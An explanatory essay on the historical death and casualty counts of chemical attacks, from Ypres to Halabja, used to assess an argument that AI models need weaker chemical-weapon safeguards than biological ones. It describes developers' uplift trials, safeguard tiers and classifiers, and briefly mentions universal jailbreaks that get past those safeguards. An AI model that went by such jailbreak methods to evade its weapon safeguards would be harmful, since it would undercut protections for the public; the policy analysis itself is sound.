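# The casualty record of chemical weapons attacks and the bounded-harm argument

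## What the bounded-harm argument says

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals used to kill or injure people by poisoning, together with the munitions or devices that deliver them. Armies first used them on a large scale in the First World War, and governments and terrorist groups have used them since. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned them since 1997. Some attacks killed nobody or a handful of people, and the worst killed a few thousand.

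That record now matters to a debate about artificial intelligence. Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), test whether a model could help someone acquire a weapon, and they add safeguards when the results worry them. According to the bounded-harm argument, chemical weapons call for less precaution than contagious biological weapons because there is a limit to the harm any one chemical attack can do, and no comparable limit for an epidemic.

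### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon is wider than a shell or bomb full of poison. Article II, in the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty), covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients that react to form them. It also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm through those chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with such munitions. Each of these is a chemical weapon on its own, even when stored separately. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals by interfering with the processes of life.

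Whether a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended purpose. The treaty exempts toxic chemicals intended for industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement and a few other uses, so long as the types and quantities fit the purpose. Chlorine is legal at a water-treatment plant, for example, but becomes a chemical weapon once somebody means to gas people with it, even if the treaty's lists don't include it.

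The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* sorts chemical agents by their effects on the body. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways. Blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide stop cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme, which disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles, and a high dose causes seizures, paralysis and unconsciousness. Riot control agents such as tear gas cause brief irritation, and they count as chemical weapons when an army uses them as a method of warfare.

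### Killed, injured, exposed, treated

A casualty is a person killed or injured. People often use the word to mean only deaths, which can greatly distort the figures for gas attacks. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper for the Future of Life Institute, write of "millions of casualties in both world wars". The phrase doesn't indicate how many of those people died.

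A chemical attack tends to produce several different counts. The number killed depends on whether it includes people who die weeks later. The number injured depends on what qualifies as an injury, since a man with streaming eyes and a man on a ventilator may both count as injured. The number exposed includes everyone the agent reached, even people who never had symptoms, and investigators often have to estimate it from where people were at the time. The number who sought treatment comes from hospitals and clinics. It includes frightened people whom the agent never touched and excludes anyone who died at the scene or stayed at home.

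The numbers of people exposed, seeking treatment and harmed in the same attack can differ widely. Suppose a release reaches 5,000 people, killing 20 and injuring 980, and 3,000 people go to hospitals. The attack has caused 1,000 casualties, so the fatality ratio, which is deaths divided by all casualties, is 2%. Dividing the deaths by the 3,000 who sought treatment gives about 0.7%, and dividing by the 5,000 exposed gives 0.4%. A writer who compares the 3,000 hospital visits from this attack with 1,000 casualties from another will conclude that this one was three times as bad, when both caused 1,000 casualties.

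The number of deaths also depends on the agent. According to the OPCW, blister agents cause many casualties, but only a small percentage of them die. A mustard attack and a nerve agent attack could therefore cause the same number of casualties but very different numbers of deaths.

Rules and tests for AI mostly count casualties rather than deaths alone, but their thresholds differ. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, uses scenarios built around attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. An attack that killed three people and seriously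 injured sixty would exceed California's threshold but not reach the study's.

### Contagious and non-contagious agents

The bounded-harm argument compares chemical weapons only with biological agents that pass from person to person. It therefore divides agents by whether they are contagious, which differs from the customary division between biological and chemical agents. Tucker (2010), writing in *The New Atlantis*, defines biological agents as living microorganisms that cause diseases such as anthrax, smallpox and plague, and chemical agents as manmade poisons.

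Smallpox is a contagious agent in this sense, because someone who catches it can infect people who were nowhere near the original release. Anthrax is a bacterium, so it falls on the same side of Tucker's line as smallpox. People who breathe in anthrax spores may fall ill and die, but they do not normally pass the disease on. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, none of whom caught it from a patient. For the purposes of this argument, anthrax is much more like a poison than like smallpox.

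Toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce, also blur the usual line between chemical and biological weapons. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention ban them as weapons. The chemical treaty lists ricin, a toxin from the seeds of the castor plant, in its strictest schedule, but Gupta and colleagues class a ricin attack as biological. Ricin is not contagious, however it is classified.

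AI developers who give biology priority are usually thinking of contagion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public assessment of the dangers its models pose, puts "biological threats with pandemic potential" first. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study of how to estimate risk from test results, likewise considers what would happen if more science graduates could synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza.

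### The premises

The idea predates the debate about AI and grew out of a complaint about the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which lumps nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together. Panofsky (1998), in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, objected that governments treated the three in contradictory ways, outlawing biological and chemical weapons while tolerating some states' possession of nuclear ones, by far the most destructive. Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, argued that the phrase obscures the distinct problems each type of weapon poses and could lead governments to choose the wrong countermeasures. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a single chemical weapon, unlike a single nuclear one, cannot inflict massive destruction, so an attacker who wanted extensive damage would need many of them, as with conventional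 arms.

AI policy has its own version of the grouping, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The bounded-harm argument separates chemical weapons from biological ones. It has four premises.

1. The quantity of agent released, and how far it spreads, limit the harm that a chemical release can do.
2. The record shows tolls of at most a few thousand deaths per attack.
3. A contagious agent has no such limit.
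4. Precaution should follow the worst case.

The conclusion of the bounded-harm argument is that an AI system able to help with chemical weapons warrants less stringent precautions than one able to help with contagious biological weapons.

Premise 1 is that physical limits cap the toll from any given quantity of poison, because poison does not reproduce, even in the people it harms, and it thins out as it travels. The casualty ceiling is the largest toll a single release could plausibly cause. Premise 2 is historical and uses a different number, the largest toll yet recorded, which comes from Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. That number counts only deaths, whereas the ceiling covers everyone killed or injured.

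Premise 3 contrasts chemicals with contagion because infections multiply. Suppose ten people catch a disease from a release and each patient infects two others. The next round brings 20 new cases, the one after that 40, and the tenth round 10,240. If a chemical poisons ten people, the number stays at ten because they don't pass the poisoning on. "No such limit" means that the amount released at the start does not fix the final toll. An epidemic still cannot grow for ever, since immunity, medicine and changes in behaviour all slow it down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes the same point when it contrasts a virus, which could spread far beyond the initial target, with "weapons with more local effects". The company's *Risk Report* quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic, over a thousand times the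 toll of any chemical attack.

Premise 4 is a judgement about policy, and the alternatives to it help to make clear what it asks for. Anterola and colleagues, who work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, recommend setting thresholds by expected harm:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm from each success. The harm AI adds is the expected annual harm with AI minus the expected annual harm without it, summed over the kinds of attack. A worst-case rule depends only on the highest value h could take, not on how many people might try or how often they would succeed.

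Anthropic's reasoning is close to the four premises but departs from them in places. Its *Risk Report* grants that attackers have used chemical weapons to extremely damaging effect, and rates the risk below that of biological weapons. It adds a point missing from the premises, that reaching a catastrophic toll with chemicals would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect the campaign before it got that far. For biological weapons, Anthropic appeals to expected harm, arguing that the consequences are large enough to matter even if few people attempt an attack. Anthropic also stops short of the conclusion. It puts biology first "for the time being" and intends to keep examining chemical threats, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons in the same thresholds.

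Chaudhry and Klein, by contrast, discuss the two dangers together without ranking them. Their first recommendation is that evaluators explicitly test whether general-purpose AI systems will help with chemical weapons.

### What a precaution bar is

Developers are concerned about uplift, the help an AI system gives someone beyond what they could do without it. Gupta and colleagues define it more specifically as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack compared with public tools alone. A model is not dangerous just because it can answer chemistry questions, since textbooks and search engines can answer them too.

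Anthropic measured uplift for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had the model, without its safeguards, scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

A precaution bar is the standard that a developer or a law applies to a capability of this kind. It sets how much evidence triggers safeguards, how strong those safeguards are, and how broad a range of content they block. A lower bar means less precaution, so it requires *more* evidence before anyone has to act.

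Anthropic activated its stronger set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Opus 4 without conclusive evidence that the model required them. In the trial, the model's uplift was below 2.8 times, the company's figure for bringing in ASL-3, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. But Anthropic's tests as a whole no longer let it confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI made a similar decision, according to the system card, or safety document, for *GPT-5*. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on its biological and chemical safeguards as a precaution.

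A developer could instead wait to act until uplift is confirmed. When Gupta and colleagues compared attack plans written with and without a model in all four CBRN domains, they confirmed a material difference only for radiological weapons. Under a rule requiring confirmation, their results would not have triggered any action on chemical weapons.

Safeguards also differ in strength. Anthropic keeps its less capable models under ASL-2, which relies mainly on usage rules, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and channels for reporting problems. ASL-3 adds classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material in real time. It also adds tighter security against theft of the model and manual vetting of customers who want an exemption from the classifiers. Outside testers can earn up to $45,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past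 the safeguards across many questions. Effort can vary by subject even within one level. The eight harmful questions these testers work from are all about biology.

Safeguards also differ in how much content they cover. For Opus 4, Anthropic's classifiers blocked what the company called a narrow class of potentially harmful information. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched a later model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. A block that wide also turns away students, doctors and researchers with ordinary questions, which is one reason a developer might want less strict safeguards wherever it thinks the risk is low enough. A rule can also leave out a subject altogether. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would require developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, which include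 biological weapons but not chemical weapons.

People who accept all four premises could therefore support quite different policies. One developer might delay chemical safeguards until a trial showed clear uplift. Another might apply the same standard of evidence as for biology but rely on refusal training without classifiers. A third might keep the classifiers at full strength but aim them only at the most lethal agents, which would allow many more answers to a chemistry student's questions while still blocking requests for how to make sarin.

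## Gas in the First World War, 1915–1918

The second premise of the bounded-harm argument is that past chemical attacks have each killed at most a few thousand people. The record begins outside the Belgian town of Ypres on 22 April 1915. Both sides had already tried tear gas to little effect, and the German army wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches. Late that afternoon its troops opened some 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines, where the French and Algerian soldiers in its path had no masks. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, puts the release at 160 tons.

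### The dead at Ypres

Popular accounts often give 5,000 dead. Hughes (2015), writing in *The Independent* on the centenary, says 5,000 soldiers died "within moments" and another 10,000 were injured. World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* gives 5,000 to 6,000 dead and 10,000 injured. Historians of the gas war tend to give much lower figures. Fitzgerald gives more than 1,000 killed and about 4,000 wounded. In *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, Simon Jones considers the number of dead impossible to calculate but suggests it may be between 800 and 1,400. *The massive use of poison gas*, on the French government's remembrance site Chemins de mémoire, gives a range of 1,000 to 5,000.

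The Allies could not count the bodies because the Germans had taken the trenches, as the reporter Will Irwin noted in the *New York Tribune* five days after the attack (reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War*). According to Simon Jones, the Germans who walked through those trenches reported few dead, and one officer told a doctor that most of the French had run away. German testimony also needs some caution. Germany's official history, translated in Humphries and Maker's *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (2007), argues that gas did not breach "the laws of humanity" and claims that gassed soldiers nearly always recovered completely.

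Gas also didn't cause all the deaths in those trenches. According to Chemins de mémoire, German infantry followed the cloud and shot at men who were still standing. The official history puts French losses that day at 18,000, a figure that combines losses from gas, shells, bullets and capture.

Simon Jones attributes the figure of 5,000 dead at Ypres to Allied propaganda, which aimed to stir up indignation in the neutral United States. The number was in print by 1917. Budko and Ivanovskii (2016), in *Use of chemical war gases at the Russian-German front*, take their figure for Ypres, 15,000 poisoned including 5,000 dead, from a booklet published in Petrograd that year.

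Later writers may have added errors. The website AirVectors gives 5,000 dead and 10,000 disabled for two days of gas attacks, the second against Canadian troops on 24 April, so some retellings may have attributed the losses from both days to a single afternoon. Writers may also have confused casualties with deaths. Fitzgerald's 1,000 killed and 4,000 wounded make 5,000 casualties, which a careless reader could easily report as 5,000 dead. Both explanations are guesses. The wartime booklet is firmer evidence, and it fits Jones's explanation.

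On Fitzgerald's figures the fatality ratio at Ypres was about 20%, far above the ratio for the war as a whole.

### The usual totals

Fitzgerald gives the totals for the whole war that most writers repeat, more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. The table below breaks them down by country, using the list in Spartacus Educational. The last column gives figures from the historian L. F. Haber, whose father Fritz led Germany's gas programme. In *Gas Warfare*, Faith (2016) reproduces Haber's estimates for the only four nations with dependable data, and warns that even these are "inherently inaccurate" because of wartime conditions and the way armies kept records.

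| Country | Deaths | Casualties (killed and injured) | Fatality ratio | Haber's casualty figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 8,109 | 188,706 | 4.3% | 186,000 (UK) |
| France | 8,000 | 190,000 | 4.2% | 130,000 |
| Germany | 9,000 | 200,000 | 4.5% | 107,000 |
| United States | 1,462 | 72,807 | 2.0% | 73,000 |
| Italy | 4,627 | 60,000 | 7.7% | – |
| Austria-Hungary | 3,000 | 100,000 | 3.0% | – |
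| Russia | 56,000 | 475,340 | 11.8% | – |
| Others | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10.0% | – |
| **All** | 91,198 | 1,296,853 | 7.0% | – |
| **All except Russia** | 35,198 | 821,513 | 4.3% | – |

Most of the deaths were Russian. Van der Kloot put the Russian share at 62% when he and Sparrow argued over these totals in an exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books* (2015). His total of 90,198 matches the table if the thousand deaths under "others" are left out. The fatality ratio for the war is 7.0% with Russia included and 4.3% without it.

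Russian soldiers may well have died at a higher rate than others, since good masks reached them late. But the Russian figures are the least reliable. The total of 475,340 casualties is less exact than it looks, because it includes a round 56,000 for the dead. Budko and Ivanovskii give about 66,000 deaths among half a million poisoned, and add that nobody knows how many times Germany attacked Russian positions with gas.

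Russian casualty figures can be badly wrong, as those for the attack near Bolimów, west of Warsaw, on 31 May 1915 show. Budko and Ivanovskii's summary gives 9,100 men poisoned and 6,000 dead, but their article also lists two other counts, 1,500 dead among 7,000 poisoned and 300 among 3,000. In *New Data on the First Gas-Balloon Attacks on the Eastern Front*, Postnikov (2020) cites a report he found in the Russian military archives by the head of the army's medical department in that sector. It recorded 8,932 men gassed, of whom 1,101 died at the front, 43 stayed in the line and 7,788 went to hospitals. A Soviet history of 1935, using figures from a day later, gave 9,038 gassed and 1,183 dead.

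Neither count includes men who died in hospital after the first few days, so the true toll was probably higher. But for 6,000 to be right, nearly 5,000 of the 7,788 hospital cases would also have had to die. Postnikov also found returns from individual regiments. In one regiment of about 3,470 men, 2,104 were gassed and 160 of them died, or about 8%. In another regiment of the same division, hit in the same attack on the same morning, 887 were gassed and 133 of them died, or about 15%.

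An error of that size over one attack means that most of the deaths in the standard total come from the country with the least reliable records, though it doesn't prove that 56,000 is too high for the whole war.

Haber also gives a lower total, putting casualties in his four countries at 496,000, compared with about 651,500 in the usual table. Nearly all the difference is in the French and German figures. If the table's death counts for all four countries are right, Haber's revision raises their combined fatality ratio from 4.1% to 5.4%, because the same number of deaths is divided by fewer casualties.

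Simon Jones puts gas deaths much lower still, at about 18,000, or less than 0.2% of battlefield deaths. He gives no breakdown, but his figure for all gas victims, half a million, is so close to Haber's 496,000 for four countries that both of his figures may cover only those four. If so, he is dividing the gas deaths of four countries' armies by the battlefield deaths of all armies. By the older total, gas caused roughly 1% of the war's nine or ten million deaths.

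Even the British death toll is open to dispute. Charles Foulkes, who commanded Britain's gas troops, put it at 6,109 in his memoir, exactly 2,000 lower than the figure in the table.

### Tons of gas per death

Fitzgerald reports that the warring countries produced more than 124,200 tons of gas. That is about 1.4 tons for each of 91,198 deaths, or about seven tons per death using Jones's figure of 18,000. It is about a tenth of a ton for each casualty.

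The combatants did not use all the gas they made, however. Budko and Ivanovskii estimate that they made 150,000 tons and used 110,000 to 130,000. Some of the gas came too late to matter. According to Simon Jones, American factories could produce 1,600 tonnes a month by November 1918, the month the war ended. Fitzgerald's figure of 124,200 tons produced may be an estimate of gas used, since it falls within Budko and Ivanovskii's range for use. Spartacus Educational's figures for the German, French and British armies, which add up to 129,000 tons used, also support this reading. If so, the figure of 1.4 tons per death still holds, though partly by luck.

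The average number of deaths per tonne for the whole war is a poor guide to what gas can do to people without protection. At Ypres, 150 tonnes of chlorine (Jones's figure for the release) killed perhaps 800 to 1,400 men, or one for every 0.1 to 0.2 tonnes. That is about ten times as deadly as the average for the war. Later in the war, armies fired a great deal of gas to silence artillery, keep troops off a piece of ground, or make the enemy fight for hours in masks, without expecting to kill many people.

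The tonnage of gas used in the war supports one part of the case for a limit on the harm from chemical weapons. Killing tens of thousands of people took three and a half years of attacks and the chemical industries of several great powers, which fits Anthropic's point about many smaller attacks.

### What masks did

Troops soon had some protection against gas. On 2 May 1915, ten days after the first attack, the Germans released more gas north of Ypres. Their official history, as Humphries and Maker present it, describes the effect on an enemy with "simple protection devices" as negligible, but also attributes this to gusting winds and a badly timed release. The devices were little more than pads soaked in neutralising solutions, which sometimes included urine. By July the British had hoods that covered the whole head. In autumn 1916 they began issuing the Small Box Respirator, a face mask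 with a separate filter, and within five months every British soldier at the front had one.

The first British gas attack, at Loos in September 1915, illustrates how masks affected deaths and hospital admissions differently. The German defenders all had masks, and the wind was unfavourable to the attackers. More than 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital as gas cases, but Simon Jones writes that two-thirds of them were more terrified than badly injured. The gas reportedly killed seven British soldiers and no Germans.

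Deaths per attack fell even though both sides added phosgene, which is far more toxic than chlorine. Fitzgerald finds that by the spring of 1917, a chlorine or phosgene attack could still injure many men but usually killed relatively few if they had proper equipment and training. For soldiers, a good mask therefore offset much of the added toxicity.

French gas masks were unreliable, filters ran out, and surprise attacks caught soldiers before they could put their masks on. Civilians in the villages behind the lines often had no masks or hadn't been trained to wear them.

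The early chlorine attacks give some idea of how deadly gas was to men without good protection. About 20% of gas casualties died at Ypres on Fitzgerald's figures, and 12% to 13% at Bolimów on the early counts. On another occasion in the east, German gas reached 1,450 of Germany's own men and killed 138, or 9.5%. These rates depend on who counted as injured, and men who ran from the cloud with sore throats may not have been recorded. Even so, all three are at least double the 4.3% for the whole war excluding Russia.

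### Mustard gas

Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917 partly because masks had made the other gases less effective. Mustard gas burns the skin, so a mask alone could not protect a soldier, and the oily liquid lingered on the ground. The British had tested it on cats in 1916 and rejected it as not lethal enough.

Mustard gas killed relatively few of its victims. German guns bombarded Ypres with it overnight on 12 July 1917, using 125 tonnes in 50,000 shells. British medical posts admitted 2,143 men, of whom 95 died, a fatality ratio of 4.4%. Simon Jones calculates that the Germans fired about 500 shells for each death. The chlorine attack near Ypres two years earlier used not much more agent but killed about ten times as many people.

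By Fitzgerald's figures, mustard gas caused more than 80% of Britain's roughly 186,000 gas casualties, and about 2.6% of those victims died. That is roughly 149,000 casualties and 3,900 deaths. All the other gases together caused about 37,000 British casualties, of whom between 6% and 11% died, depending on whether the British death total is 6,109 or 8,109. Mustard gas was therefore less lethal per victim than the other gases taken together, but it still accounted for about half to two-thirds of Britain's gas deaths.

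The low ratio of deaths to casualties was among soldiers whose armies could evacuate them, wash them and give them clean uniforms. In July 1917 the Germans shelled Armentières, a French town where many people still lived. Mustard gas caused 675 civilian casualties, of whom 86 died, or 12.7%. That was nearly three times the ratio among soldiers at Ypres earlier that month. Many of the victims were elderly, and many could not or would not leave the contaminated area.

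### What the counts leave out

The official number of civilian gas casualties for the war is about 5,200, but Fitzgerald, following Haber, thinks the real number was much higher. Armentières alone had 675, and gas clouds regularly blew through villages near the front.

The battlefield totals exclude munitions workers. At one British plant that filled gas shells, one worker in nine fell ill or was injured, and at another every worker was. Edgewood Arsenal, the main American plant, recorded 925 casualties and three deaths in seven months. An American officer who inspected a German factory after the war suspected that gas had killed several men there but could not prove it. Injuries at the plants seem to have been common and immediate deaths few, so including the workers would probably raise the number of victims and lower the fatality ratio.

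Deaths after the war are much harder to estimate. Foulkes admitted that his British total left them out. In an exchange with Van der Kloot, Sparrow, a critical-care paediatrician, argued that the real toll "may easily have run to several hundred thousand" once one adds lung disease and cancer, but she offered no calculation. A toll of 300,000 would require about 200,000 later deaths, or one in six of the 1.2 million survivors listed in the table. Mustard gas does cause cancer, but the lung cancer deaths that she called well documented followed prolonged exposure, which fits factory workers better than soldiers gassed once. She is right that the true number must be higher than the standard totals, which count deaths during the war, but she gave little support for her estimate of how much higher.

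The same letters show how errors enter these figures. Sparrow's original article had attributed all 90,000 deaths to mustard gas, and Van der Kloot pointed out that most of the dead were Russians, who rarely if ever faced it. Sparrow's correction then described 1.29 million soldiers as injured in addition to the dead, although that total includes the dead.

Other errors inflated the count of gas casualties. Doctors struggled to tell gassed men from frightened ones. Fitzgerald describes a platoon of machine gunners who reported to an aid post with stomach pains, convinced that gas had contaminated their food. They recovered after bicarbonate of soda, rest and reassurance. Wherever such men were recorded as gas casualties, gas injuries looked more common and less deadly than they were.

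### Was gas a failure?

Historians disagree about whether gas was worth using. Haber judged it a failure, mainly because respirators reduced its effects and it never changed the course of the war. Simon Jones, nearly as dismissive, calls its share of the deaths negligible and thinks armies kept it off the battlefields of the Second World War because other weapons worked better.

The opposing argument, that gas was militarily useful, rests on its effects on the men it did not kill. After the first mustard bombardment, the Germans reported that the British guns were almost silent for two days. American soldiers injured by chlorine spent an average of 60 days away from the front, and those injured by phosgene or mustard about 46. Fitzgerald argues that wounding men had its own value in a war of attrition. The armies seem to have agreed. By Jones's account, half of all the shells the Germans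 fired in their 1918 offensives were gas shells.

This dispute does little to change the death toll, since neither side claims that gas killed soldiers at anything like the rate of high explosive, but it does affect how far the low fatality ratio applies to other attacks. By 1917 the armies were using gas largely to injure, exhaust and obstruct men who had masks, so a low ratio is what one would expect. Van der Kloot concluded from the ratio that the gases were "relatively merciful weapons". That may be fair for British infantrymen in 1918, but it is much less convincing for the people of Armentières.

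### Ethiopia and China

Between the wars, most gas victims had no masks. Italian aircraft sprayed and bombed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with gas during the invasion of 1935–36, and Japan used chemical weapons in China during the war of 1937–45. Fitzgerald mentions both campaigns and Spain's use of gas in Morocco but gives no casualty figures for any of them, and the counts for Ethiopia and China are poor. This is a large gap in the record because these campaigns resemble later attacks more than the Western Front does. Simon Jones observes that since 1919 attackers have used chemical weapons almost exclusively against unprotected people, usually civilians, as Iraq did at Halabja in 1988. A fatality ratio of 4%, drawn largely from soldiers with masks, doctors and clean uniforms, could badly understate how deadly gas was for Ethiopian villagers.

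## Iraq's chemical attacks and Halabja, 1983–1988

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and began using chemical weapons in 1983, when its army was on the defensive. The victims included soldiers at the front, some of whom had masks, and unprotected townspeople. The worst attack was on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, and the second premise of the bounded-harm argument is based on its casualty figure.

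### The gas war against Iran

Iraq first used mustard gas in August 1983, according to a CIA assessment, GulfLINK's *Iran-Iraq* (1986). Iraq later added nerve agents, and its gas caused about 8,000 casualties during the Iranian offensives of February and March 1986. Razavi, Salamati and colleagues (2012), in *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans*, report that Iraq carried out 387 chemical attacks on Iranian soldiers over the whole war and used more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas.

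Iraq took years to make gas have much effect in battle. In 1986 the CIA thought gas was affecting the fighting less than before, even though Iraq was using more of it. By the end of the war Iraq was using mass nerve agent strikes in its offensives, according to a 1991 CIA report that The Vindicator, an American newspaper, later described. The chemical weapons researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, dates the change to early 1988, more than four years after the first large-scale attacks.

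Several estimates put Iran's chemical casualties at about 50,000. The Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War* (2018) gives 25,600 by April 1988 and perhaps 45,000 by the ceasefire that August. The CIA's 1991 report gives 50,000, a figure the agency labelled "not finally evaluated intelligence". Iranian medical papers often cite higher figures. *Long-term effects of sulfur mustard on civilians’ mental health* refers to over 100,000 soldiers with severe injuries, and *Healthcare Utilization and Expenditures among Iranian Chemical Warfare Survivors* cites 64,190 survivors on the register of Iran's veterans' foundation. A register can include people who fell ill years after exposure, which may partly explain why it exceeds the wartime counts.

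The number of deaths is less certain. The Dupuy Institute gives the total by April 1988 as "260 (sic 2,600?)", which suggests that a zero may be missing. The fatality ratio is 1% if the total is 260 and 10% if it is 2,600.

Other estimates support the higher figure. In 1989 an Iranian doctor estimated that about 500 Iranians had died of cyanide poisoning, which The Trench describes as roughly a tenth of all Iranian gas deaths, so the total would be about 5,000. A British article quoted by the Dupuy Institute also gives 5,000 dead, with 40,000 to 50,000 injured. *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent* cites 2,000 and 3,500 immediate deaths from mustard gas and nerve agents, or 5,500 if the two figures don't overlap. These estimates may all come from the same Iranian source, but they are all far above a few hundred.

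About 5,000 deaths among 50,000 casualties is a death rate of 10%, more than double the 4.3% for the First World War excluding Russia. Individual attacks could be much less deadly. On the Majnoon front in June 1988, Iran claimed 60 soldiers killed and 4,000 wounded by gas, or 1.5%. In June 1987, Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on the Iranian town of Sardasht, killing about 130 of some 8,000 people exposed, by the usual figures.

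Gas caused only a small share of Iran's war deaths. *Quality of life in chemical warfare survivors with ophthalmologic injuries* puts the country's war dead at more than 200,000, so 5,000 gas deaths would be less than 2.5% of the total.

### 16 March 1988

Halabja is a town in Iraqi Kurdistan, a few miles from the Iranian border. It normally had about 40,000 people, but displaced villagers had raised the population to 60,000 or more. Kurdish fighters, known as peshmerga, had allied with Iran against the Iraqi government, and in mid-March they and Iranian troops took the town. *First Anfal*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's investigation into Iraq's campaign against the Kurds, reconstructs what followed from interviews and captured Iraqi documents.

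Iraq's counterattack began mid-morning with artillery and conventional air strikes, apparently including napalm or phosphorus. Families went into the air-raid shelters they had built near their homes. At about 3 p.m. they noticed an unusual smell, which many compared to sweet apples. Some pressed wet cloths to their faces or tried to plug the gaps around the door, but eventually they had to come out. Dead people and animals lay in the streets, and Iranian soldiers in gas masks and protective clothing were moving among them. The gas had fallen mainly on the north of the town, well away from the military bases. Survivors' symptoms were consistent with both mustard gas and a nerve agent such as sarin.

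Those who could walk fled towards Iran that night in freezing rain, many of them barefoot, and many children died on the way. About 6,000 people gathered at two ruined villages near the border. Iranian helicopters reached them late in the afternoon, apparently the next day. Military doctors injected them with atropine, an antidote to nerve agents, before the helicopters flew them out, but some died later in Iran.

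### How many died

Estimates of the death toll differed from the start. Cultural Survival's *The Real Victims of the Iran-Iraq War* collects the first press reports. On 22 March the London *Times* quoted Iranian officials in the area as saying that 3,000 people had died, while the *New York Times* reported Iran's claim, made at the United Nations, that 5,000 had died. Four days later a *New York Times* editorial gave the figure as "more than 100".

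The table below gives the main estimates. The figures from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and the Belgian toxicologist come from *When Saddam Hussein gassed 5,000 Kurds at Halabja*, an article by the news agency AFP published by Nation. Chivers (2002) reported the Kurdish doctors' estimate of the injured in *Iraqi Village Still Suffering From '88 Gas Attack*. Many sources give the usual range, including the Kurdistan Regional Government's *Halabja*.

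| Who made the estimate | Dead | Injured | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials in the area, March 1988 | 3,000 | 10,000 | Not stated |
| Iran's official figures, March 1988 | More than 5,500 | About 7,000 | Not stated |
| French MSF team, 1988 | 2,000–3,000 | – | Medical mission; method not stated |
| Belgian toxicologist, May 1988 | 3,800 | 10,000 "poisoned" | Samples identified the gases; method of counting not stated |
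| Shorsh Resool, Kurdish researcher | At least 3,200 | – | Names collected from survivors |
| Usual range | 3,200–5,000 | 7,000–10,000 | Resool's names for the minimum; early round figures for the rest |
| Kurdish doctors, 2002 | – | 15,000–20,000 | Not stated |

Only Resool's figure has a known method. He systematically interviewed survivors and collected the names of more than 3,200 people who had died. Human Rights Watch reasonably treats this total as a minimum. Where a whole family died, there may have been nobody left to name them, and townspeople may not have known the displaced villagers living among them.

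The burials fit Resool's list. Iranian forces buried an estimated 3,000 victims in mass graves on the edge of town. According to the Kurdistan Memory Programme, residents who returned after 1991 found the remains of hundreds more in cellars, including 122 bodies in one and as many as 200 in another. An Iraqi memorandum written four days after the attack seems to put the dead at about 2,500 in the town and 900 to 1,000 nearby, which is close to Resool's estimate. MSF's range of 2,000 to 3,000 therefore looks too low.

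The figure of 5,000 is less secure. It came from Iran within a week of the attack, too soon for a careful count, and others have repeated it since. *First Anfal* lists press reports giving 4,000, 5,000, 5,500, 6,000 and 7,000, and finds that most reports relied on Kurdish or Iranian estimates. The true number could still be around 5,000 if it includes people who died on the road and in Iranian hospitals as well as those who died in the town.

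The toxicologist's figure of 3,800 is plausible, but it isn't clear how he could have counted. He was probably Aubin Heyndrickx of Ghent, who visited in April and whom The Trench calls very controversial. He brought back six samples. Testing samples can help identify a gas, but it can't establish how many people died.

Estimates of the injured are even less reliable. The usual range of estimates gives a fatality ratio at Halabja of between 24% and 42%, higher than at Ypres. If the Kurdish doctors are right about the injured, the same range of deaths gives a ratio of 14% to 25%. The doctors gave their estimate fourteen years after the attack and may have included people whose illness developed slowly. The early figures probably missed people with milder injuries who had fled.

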